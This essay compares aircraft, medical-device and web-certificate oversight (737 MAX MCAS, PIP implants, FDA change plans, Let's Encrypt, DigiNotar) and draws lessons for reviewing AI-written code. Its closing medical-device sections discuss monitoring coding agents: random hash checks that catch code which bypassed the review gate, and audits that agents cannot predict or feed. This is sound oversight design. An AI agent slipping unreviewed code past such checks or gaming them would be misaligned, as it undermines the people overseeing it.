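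A company can therefore let a coding agent write the fuel warning now, if other people verify every line as DO-178C requires. This reduces the time saved, because verification is much of the work at the higher levels. The company would also have to decide who counts as the developer. It should probably be the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions, since the code may repeat any misunderstanding she had of the requirement. Using the same agent to write the code and its tests would defeat the purpose of independence, even in separate sessions.

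Relying on the agent's code without that verification would require TQL-1. It's hard to see how a large language model could meet it, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can trace to written requirements. Olivier Charrier of the software company Wind River asks in *AI-Based Tooling* (2026) whether an AI tool can earn certification credit without a person's involvement, given that its results are probabilistic approximations.

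An AI reviewer is somewhat easier to qualify, because TQL-5 qualification depends more on what a tool does than on how its makers built it. A company could test the reviewer on planted faults, but a reviewer required to find every missing range check would fail if it missed one in fifty. A new model version would also need a new assessment, which is awkward when the vendor chooses the model, as GitHub does for Copilot's reviews.

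Regulators and standards bodies are preparing AI rules that mostly concern machine learning inside aircraft systems. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft excludes uses above level C. They had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

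The joint standard is meant to fill a gap, because nobody can trace a trained model's internal design to the aircraft's requirements. But people can read the code an AI model writes and trace it to requirements, so that code can go through DO-178C like any other code.

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The agency will extend them to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on more autonomous systems and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, for comment until 12 August. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains the agency's general approach but is not a procedure for approving an AI coding tool. Neither agency is publicly known to have accepted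 a large language model as a qualified code generator.

### Employees who act for the regulator

DO-178C does not specify who decides whether a developer has met the standard's objectives, and in the United States it is often another employee of the same company. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an approved organisation can do certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the regulator.

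A member of the unit might examine a colleague's test report and find that a system complies with a regulation. She and her manager both work for Boeing, but she is supposed to represent the FAA when she makes that finding. When the MAX was certified, Boeing also chose the unit's members. About 1,500 Boeing employees served in the unit, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

In IEEE's terms, a Boeing employee who certifies on the FAA's behalf may have technical independence if she took no part in the design. Her managerial independence depends on whether Boeing's managers interfere with her work. She has no financial independence because Boeing pays her. Medical-device makers also pay the bodies that certify their products.

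### What the assessors did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

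MCAS originally worked only at high speed and needed two kinds of sensor reading. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let a single angle-of-attack sensor trigger it. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total (ch-aviation, 2026).

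The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS to Boeing's ODA unit. The assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the activation but not the sensor failure that triggered it, which also set off several other warnings at once. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could cause a disaster. The software did what Boeing had specified, so a reviewer who compared the code with its requirements would have found nothing wrong.

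News of the 2016 change to MCAS did not reach everyone who needed it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers said they did not, and neither did the staff who decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency had agreed. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. Only one of the two was prosecuted, and a jury acquitted him.

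Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. A September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

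The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Several employees with delegated authority knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents from the unit said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are concerning because the unit's members are supposed to be able to withhold approval from an aircraft, though the survey doesn't show that pressure changed any finding about MCAS.

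In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as a reason to change them.

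### Grounding and return

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on how to respond to the fault, but it let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged the new instructions sufficient while Boeing prepared the fix.

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, because both aircraft were new and had crashed shortly after take-off. EASA followed on 12 March and called its decision a precaution, since it could not rule out that the two crashes had similar causes. The FAA said the same day that it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March because satellite tracking data showed similarities between the two flight paths. The FAA did the same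 a few hours later, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

China and Europe suspended approval because the crashes plausibly shared a cause, while the FAA waited for data linking them. Waiting can avoid needless disruption, but it risked another crash. One might have expected the FAA to act first, since it had better access to Boeing's information than any foreign regulator.

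The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 and set these conditions for each aircraft and airline:

- New software had to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, activate MCAS only once for each high-angle event, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it.
- Airlines had to separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before returning an aircraft to service.
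- Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

Foreign regulators had usually relied on the FAA's certification of American aircraft without repeating much of the work. Doubts about the FAA's approval of the MAX made them less willing to do so. EASA did its own review before clearing the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

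### What Congress changed, and what Boeing may certify now

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new transport aircraft. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants for Transport Category* explains this duty. The FAA must now approve the members of an ODA unit, who may contact the agency directly, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. The provision that most directly addresses the mistaken assumption behind MCAS limits delegation of findings on critical design features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

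The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026, is the first commercial aircraft to meet the Act in full, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). It has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that newly certificated 737s must have the improved protections from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. A stricter rule in aviation therefore doesn't automatically cancel approvals under the old one, and aircraft that don't yet meet the new requirements can carry passengers until the deadline.

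Boeing has regained one of its delegated powers. Since 20 July 2026, it may issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Each certificate confirms at the end of production that one aircraft is safe to operate. As Airways points out, this doesn't mean Boeing is certifying the designs again. The FAA itself issued the design approval for the MAX 10.

The FAA had taken this power away for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing's ODA unit continued its other certification work, and in 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for three years. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates in alternating weeks on 29 September 2025. After eight months of data, the FAA reported comparable quality findings whether Boeing or the agency did the work.

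This was a sensible way to restore Boeing's authority. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient than the FAA's inspectors, they would probably have reported fewer faults on the same production line. But the agency's announcement gives no numbers, and Boeing's staff knew they were being evaluated. The comparison also covers only production, so it can't show whether Boeing's unit would now handle another system like MCAS well.

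### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that the people who design aircraft understand them best, and that a regulator could never employ enough specialists. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take the agency roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA also delegated work before ODA existed, and American airline travel became much safer while the agency was using delegation. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary endorsed the system, while recommending improvements, and concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

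The safety record is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because training, engines and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Elwell's point about numbers is stronger. It supports delegating some certification work, but not necessarily the certification of a novel function that can move the aircraft's tail based on one sensor.

Defenders of delegation can also point out that the FAA made some of the worst decisions itself. It kept control over pilot training, for instance, but agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual because its staff lacked the relevant information. The FAA also gave final approval to an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 without catching that the bolts retaining a panel were missing, and the panel blew out in flight in January 2024. Boeing had delivered that aircraft in October 2023, when only the FAA could issue a MAX's airworthiness certificate.

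The official inquiries are therefore stronger evidence against badly supervised delegation than against delegation itself. A company could similarly let a product team review its own AI-written code, since the team may know that code best, but somebody outside the team should decide which changes it may approve and should see any unfavourable test results.

### Differences from code review

Aircraft certification is required by law, and the FAA can ground a fleet or take away Boeing's delegated powers. When a software company's own approval process fails, usually only the company can tighten it, and a team that has just promised customers a feature may be reluctant to do so.

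The pace is different too. Boeing and the FAA spent about five years certifying the first MAX, while Anthropic merges tens of thousands of changes a day. Verifying every change to level A would stop most software development and would be wasteful for most changes. Software companies can also release changes in stages and roll them back. An airline can't test uncertain flight-control software on a small share of its passengers, so regulators have to find more of the faults beforehand.

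An AI reviewer has no career to protect, so the pressure that Boeing's staff reported would take another form, such as a change to the reviewer's instructions. The law can protect an employee who refuses to sign, but an AI reviewer's protection has to come from limits on who controls its settings.

DO-178C's levels also measure only danger to the aircraft and the people aboard. The bookkeeping company's invoice query would therefore be level E, which has no objectives, although a mistake in it could show thousands of customers' invoices to strangers. A company that borrows the idea of levels needs its own scale of harm. Someone outside the product team should assign the level, because Boeing's rating of MCAS shaped every check that followed.

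## Medical devices: the PIP implants and changes approved in advance

In the European Union, a manufacturer of riskier medical devices, such as pacemakers or breast implants, needs a certificate from a notified body, a private company that a national authority designates and supervises. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. France's regulator, ANSM, does not authorise devices itself (ANSM, 2024). Notified bodies assess them before sale, the manufacturer takes responsibility for their conformity, and ANSM monitors the market.

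A notified body's auditors have more managerial independence than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, because they don't work for the manufacturer. But their financial independence is weak, because a manufacturer that finds them too strict can take its next contract to another notified body. The EU still uses this model, and its Cyber Resilience Act extends it to some software products.

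### What TÜV Rheinland saw

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in France, and its notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Under the European directive then in force, TÜV examined the design dossier, which described the implant and its manufacture, and certified the design. It also audited PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to make every implant match that design, and returned periodically to check that PIP followed them.

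From late 2002, PIP secretly used an unapproved gel. Protard and Lough (2021), in *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, describe it as cheap, industrial-grade silicone. PIP hid this gel during the annual audits, according to the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence.

The directive allowed TÜV to make unannounced visits, test products and demand any information it needed. TÜV made eight visits from 1998 to 2008, all announced in advance, according to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach.

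PIP could hide drums of gel for a day, but its gel purchases were visible in records open to the auditors. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted in *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) that these records showed PIP buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none at all in 2004. The timing makes this worse, because the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class in September 2003 and required those already on sale to go through a new assessment before March 2004.

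The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected PIP after reports of ruptured implants increased. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in 2018 that about 30,000 French women had received PIP implants and that surgeons had removed them from more than 18,000.

### When a certifier has to be suspicious

PIP became insolvent, and its insurer's liability was capped at €3 million. That came to about €460 for each victim, according to the French law article *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Many victims therefore sued TÜV.

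One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 in the German courts. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. She lost both at first instance and on appeal, where the court held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients and that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything improper. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU what the directive required.

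Unlike the appeal court, the CJEU said that the purpose of certification was to protect patients. But it held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read business records. They did have to be alert, and once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to decide whether its certificate could remain valid. The court left national law to determine when a patient could claim compensation for a breach.

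This left a gap, because an auditor who never checks the accounts will seldom find evidence of fraud. French courts took ten years to close that gap. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The court awarded 1,700 women provisional payments of €3,400 each. An appeal court in Aix found in 2015 that TÜV was not at fault, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed that decision and ordered a new trial in Paris.

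By 2021 appeal courts had begun to rule for some of the victims. The Aix court, ruling in another case, said the mismatch between gel and implants had called for further investigation, especially surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud. In May the Paris court also found TÜV negligent, but only from September 2006.

The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. It held that September 2006 was too late a starting point, since the earlier accounts already justified a surprise visit. *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023) also corrected a lower court for going back too far. That court had blamed TÜV for certified implants going back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the court itself thought TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. A certifier's responsibility therefore depends on what it could have seen at the time.

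TÜV disputed even partial liability. Its lawyer argued that the Paris ruling contradicted both the CJEU and a January 2021 decision by the appeal court in Versailles, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. TÜV's position has some merit, because PIP went to some trouble to deceive its auditors, and auditors are not fraud investigators. But checking whether a factory has bought enough of its main ingredient is ordinary auditing, and PIP's deception did not prevent that check.

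### Surprise visits and stricter supervision

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Schmitt ruling then raised doubts about whether they had to, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*. The EU settled the question two months later by adopting its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Several of its rules, as adopted, read like a response to PIP:

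| Weakness of the old system | Rule in the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers could prepare for every visit | An unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of devices |
| Nobody had to compare materials with output | For the highest-risk devices, a check, where appropriate, that quantities of materials match the number of finished devices |
| An auditor could visit the same manufacturer for many years | As a rule, no more than three consecutive years for a lead auditor |
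| Each country designated its own notified bodies | Experts from the Commission and other countries join the assessment before designation |

Notified bodies must also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and doesn't correct the problem in time. The old directive contained almost the same rule, so TÜV already had the power to withdraw PIP's certificates, but it never gathered the evidence that would have made it do so. Under the 2017 regulation, manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, but if a notified body loses its designation, the national authority must now make it suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

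A reviewer of AI-written code is in TÜV's position if it sees only the description, changed lines and test results that the authoring agent supplies. The agent that wrote the invoice fix could honestly report that all its tests had passed even if the fix was wrong, and a longer report wouldn't help. The reviewer has to collect some evidence itself, for example by running the new query on data the agent has never seen.

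A company could also adapt the comparison of gel with implants by regularly picking a server at random and checking that the hash of the software running there matches that of an approved revision. This would reveal code that had bypassed the gate, which reviewing pull requests cannot do. Agents should not be able to predict which servers or changes will get the extra check, or supply the records used for it.

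### A plan for changes nobody has made yet

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides whether riskier devices may be sold. It has traditionally reviewed a device at one point in time and required a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This approach suits an artificial hip better than a diagnostic program that its makers want to retrain as new data arrive.

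The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, can later make the planned changes without asking again. Plans are optional, as agency staff stressed in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must achieve.
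- The modification protocol specifies how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA's detailed advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, issued under that title in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. Neither version is legally binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current version also covers labelling and the changes that still require a new submission.

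Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to check that it followed the protocol, that the update reached the pass marks, and that the plan describes the change. If so, it documents the change and releases the update. Otherwise, it will usually need a new submission.

### A hospital monitor inside and outside its plan

In a hypothetical example from 2024, the FDA describes intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but the model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall only by a small margin fixed in advance. The FDA gives no numbers, so suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points.

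The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 2,000 recorded emergencies. The model detects 1,790 of them, or 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88.2% to 90.8%. False alarms fall by a third. The whole interval is above the 87% limit, so the update is within the plan if the fall in false alarms is also statistically significant.

If the manufacturer had tested only 400 emergencies and detected 358, the result would also have been 89.5%, but the interval would have started at about 86.5%, too low to rule out an unacceptable loss. The protocol therefore has to specify both the pass mark and how much evidence is enough.

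Suppose the retrained model also turns out to predict instability. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate are as good as before, and the manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability. This needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Doctors would also use an early warning differently from an alarm about an emergency that has already started.

A planned change can fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tests it. In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer must then make a new submission, even if the results look good.

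The monitor's plan compares each update with the original device, not with the previous update. If each update could instead be three percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The developers worked under an authorised plan that held the new version to the same statistical targets as the original. They didn't use any patient's data for both training and testing, so the model couldn't score well by memorising cases from training.

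### How often manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers have had planned changes approved in advance. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the barriers to using the plans.

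Other counts differ, even for the same period. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026. Of these, 22 dated from 2025, leaving 12 for all other years, fewer than the first paper counted for 2024 alone. Inconsistent official records may explain part of the difference, since the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary for nine of the 34 devices.

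The preprint also found that the public summaries never mentioned continuous monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may include these, but hospitals relying on the summaries can't tell. They may learn what the manufacturer is allowed to change without learning how far the device's performance must fall before the manufacturer has to retrain it.

### Approving a class of code changes

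A software company could likewise approve routine changes in advance. The bookkeeping company, for example, might allow agents to rewrite invoice queries to make them faster or to restore missing invoices. Its protocol would require running each new query for 500 test customers and comparing the results with lists prepared by someone other than the agent. The change would fail if even a single invoice were missing or belonged to another customer.

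The faulty eleven-line fix belongs to this class but would fail the test, so it could not be merged. A change that added cancelled invoices to the download would be outside the class because it alters what the download is supposed to contain, so a person would have to approve it.

This works only if the limits are testable, so a class such as "small bug fixes" would not qualify. The company should also rerun the whole protocol after combining the change with the latest main branch. If a customer still receives someone else's invoice, the company should suspend advance approval for all query changes until someone finds the gap in the protocol.

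The comparison is limited because the FDA examines specific changes that a manufacturer expects to make, while coding agents spend much of their time on requests nobody foresaw. A plan like this would probably cover dependency updates, speed improvements and other repetitive work, and leave new features to ordinary review.

### Recall and withdrawal of approval

If a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. A device can also prove unsafe even though its maker followed every rule. The FDA then has separate powers to deal with the devices already in use and with the permission to sell more.

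| | Recall | Withdrawal of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Devices already sold | The legal permission to sell the device |
| Who acts | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes on the FDA's order | The FDA, after notice and the chance of a hearing |
| Effect | The manufacturer removes or corrects the devices | Sales must stop |
| Unaffected | The approval usually stands | Devices already in hospitals or patients |

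A recalled device can be corrected and kept in use. If the hospital monitor missed emergencies because of a software fault, the manufacturer could send corrected software and the hospitals would keep their monitors. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the FDA can then order a recall. It can also suspend an approval while it considers withdrawing it.

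Strictly speaking, only the highest-risk devices have an approval to withdraw. Most AI-enabled devices have instead gone through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A clearance is harder to take back than an approval. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not simply rescind its clearance of a knee implant as a mistake, and should have used the formal procedure for reclassifying devices.

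Implants are the clearest example of why withdrawal alone is not enough. Stopping PIP's sales in 2010 protected future patients, but hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants, which could not be fixed by an update. The French health ministry recommended that all the women concerned have them removed as a precaution (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021), and each removal required another operation.

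## Web security certificates: revoking one approval or an issuer

A web certificate can become useless within hours because browsers accept or reject it on each new connection, whereas an implant stays in the patient after its approval ends. The certificate industry sets written deadlines for revocation but has a long history of missing them.

A certificate authority, such as the company DigiCert or the non-profit Let's Encrypt, vouches for websites. A site's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one on the server and sends the public one to the authority. The operator must also prove control of the domain name, for instance by placing a random value at an agreed address on the site. Authorities now have to confirm most such checks from several points on the internet, which makes it harder to fool them by rerouting traffic in one region. They also look up the domain's CAA record,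 where the domain's owner can list the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. If the checks pass, the authority signs a certificate that ties the domain name to the public key.

The visitor's browser traces the signature on the site's certificate back to a root certificate in its root store, the list of authorities it accepts. It also checks that the server holds the private key that matches the site's certificate.

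Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements* (2026), the authority issuing a certificate warrants that it had a procedure for checking the applicant's right to the domain name, followed it at the time of issue and described it accurately. A fraudster can still get a valid certificate for a domain he owns, so the warranty covers less than many visitors assume.

### Who audits the authorities, and who admits them

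The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of certificate authorities and software makers. Its rules bind an authority only because browser makers enforce them. An outside auditor must examine each authority at least once a year, and the authority must publish the report within three months. The authority itself also checks a random sample of at least 3% of its new certificates every quarter.

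The authority hires and pays its auditor, much as PIP paid TÜV. The CA/Browser Forum requires the auditor's "independence from the subject of the audit" but leaves the section on the auditor's relationship with the authority blank. Browser makers partly make up for this. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can refuse an auditor who meets the Forum's qualifications, or order a new audit at the authority's expense.

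Ordinary audit reports also reveal little about what the auditor tested, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, authorities that serve websites will need a second report listing their controls, the auditor's tests and any failures. Mozilla expects to read these reports only when it has a reason to, such as an incident.

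Each browser maker decides which authorities to accept. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires applicants to have undergone at least one complete audit and to use root keys no more than five years old. Google then weighs an authority's value to Chrome's users against the risk of including it. Mozilla leaves the decision to appointed staff and volunteers, and anyone who objects can appeal to a Firefox leadership committee. Google has a conflict of interest because it runs an authority itself, but it doesn't depend on fees from the authorities it judges.

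### Grounds and deadlines

An authority has either 24 hours or five days to revoke a website's certificate, depending on what went wrong. The main grounds fall into four kinds:

| Kind | Within 24 hours | Within five days |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | The proof of control over the domain is unreliable, or the holder never authorised the request | Other information in the certificate is wrong |
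| Compromised key | An outsider has the private key or can easily compute it | The method used to generate the key was flawed |
| Changed facts | | The holder has lost the right to the domain name, or other details have materially changed |
| Issuer's breach of procedure | | The authority broke the industry's rules or its own, or has lost the right to issue |

Holders can also have their own certificates revoked within 24 hours without giving a reason, while authorities have five days to revoke a certificate that has been misused. The shorter deadline mostly covers cases where an impostor could already be using the site's name. Until the CA/Browser Forum (2018) relaxed the timetable, authorities had 24 hours to revoke a certificate, whatever the reason.

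Anyone can report a problem, and the authority must investigate and give a preliminary answer within 24 hours. The time allowed for revocation starts when the report arrives, so a slow investigation doesn't extend it.

### Three million certificates at Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt accepted proof of control over a domain for 30 days, but it had to check the domain's CAA record again if the last check was more than eight hours old when it issued a certificate. One certificate can cover several domain names. If ten of them needed a new check, the software picked one and checked it ten times.

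The incident report by jsha (2020), in the *Let's Encrypt* thread on Mozilla's public bug tracker, traces this to a common mistake in Go programming. A loop built one entry for each domain, but all the entries pointed to the same place in memory, so they ended up with the same name. The programmer had guarded against this mistake for one variable but missed it for another. One automatic test counted the entries but didn't check their contents, and another used a certificate with only one domain, where the fault made no difference.

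Let's Encrypt deployed the faulty code in August 2019. On 18 February 2020, users reported odd error messages, and one suggested that some checks might not be happening. Staff looked at the logs and mistakenly concluded that only the messages were wrong. An engineer found the real problem on 29 February at 03:08 UTC. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and resumed at 05:22 with corrected software.

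That left 3,048,289 valid certificates, about 2.6% of the total, issued without a proper check. Few can have done any harm, because a domain's owner would have had to forbid Let's Encrypt from issuing after an earlier successful validation, and somebody would then have had to request another certificate within about a month. Let's Encrypt therefore asked to be excused from revoking them all, in a second tracker thread, *Let's Encrypt*, posted by jaas. Mozilla replied that it grants no exceptions. An authority that misses the deadline has to decide for itself that revocation would do more harm, explain why in public and accept a finding in its next audit.

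By the deadline, five days after the discovery, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%. Sites had already replaced nearly all of these. It also gave top priority to 445 certificates for domains whose CAA records at the time forbade it to issue. About two thirds of the 1,336,893 certificates it left unrevoked were still in use. Let's Encrypt argued in the second thread that mass revocation would have taught visitors to click past security warnings, or to switch off revocation checks and leave them off.

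Twice a week, staff searched for certificates that sites had already replaced, and revoked them. The number outstanding fell to 685,234 by 27 March and 124,940 by 4 May, and none remained by 29 May. This was quicker than waiting for all the certificates to expire, which would have taken at most 90 days, the lifetime of a Let's Encrypt certificate.

The decision was reasonable given how small the risk was. But an authority has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own mistakes are harmless, so Mozilla's insistence on a public explanation is a sensible safeguard. A stricter September 2026 copy of the rules, which includes an amendment then still under review, requires revocation within 24 hours when an authority fails to check CAA records. That would have given Let's Encrypt one day instead of five.

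Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* calls late revocation a "long-standing challenge". Since December 2025, certificate authorities have had to declare that they maintain a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. A draft discussed on Mozilla's policy list, *MRSP 3.0*, would have required them to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days as part of the test. The Forum's rule instead calls for simulations and similar exercises that don't affect working certificates. This avoids disrupting customers, but it doesn't show whether they would replace their certificates in time.

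### Distrusting an issuer

Revoking certificates one at a time works only if the authority that issued them knows which ones are bad and is willing to revoke them. Otherwise, browser makers can distrust the authority and stop accepting its certificates, faulty or not. Like grounding the 737 MAX, distrusting an authority affects many customers who did nothing wrong.

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, was the clearest case for removing an issuer. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the ones it found, but told neither the browser makers nor the public. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of that report.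 The security firm Fox-IT later found that the false Google certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. It also found serial numbers that nobody could match to a known certificate, so nobody could compile a complete revocation list. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for public services, had to take over the company's operations while it found replacements, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September.

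Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, and removing it took more than a year. It had let partner companies check applicants but had not supervised those companies properly. In March 2017 Google's engineers said an inquiry into 127 doubtful certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec replied that only the 127 were faulty and that they had harmed nobody. Both claims could be true, because Google's complaint was that nobody could rely on the checks behind the other certificates.

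Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which began issuing replacements from its own systems in December 2017. Chrome began rejecting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla postponed its final step that month because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not yet replaced their certificates.

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that November. Entrust had not suffered a break-in, but Google cited several years of rule breaches and unkept promises to improve. Chrome kept accepting certificates issued before the cut-off until they expired, so customers could change supplier at their next renewal. Entrust at first resold another authority's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to its competitor Sectigo in 2025.

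Google Chrome now normally phases out authorities in this way. Chrome uses the time stamp that a public log adds to each certificate, so an authority can't evade the cut-off by backdating certificates. The method suits an authority that has become unreliable, but it would not have helped against DigiNotar, whose existing certificates were the danger.

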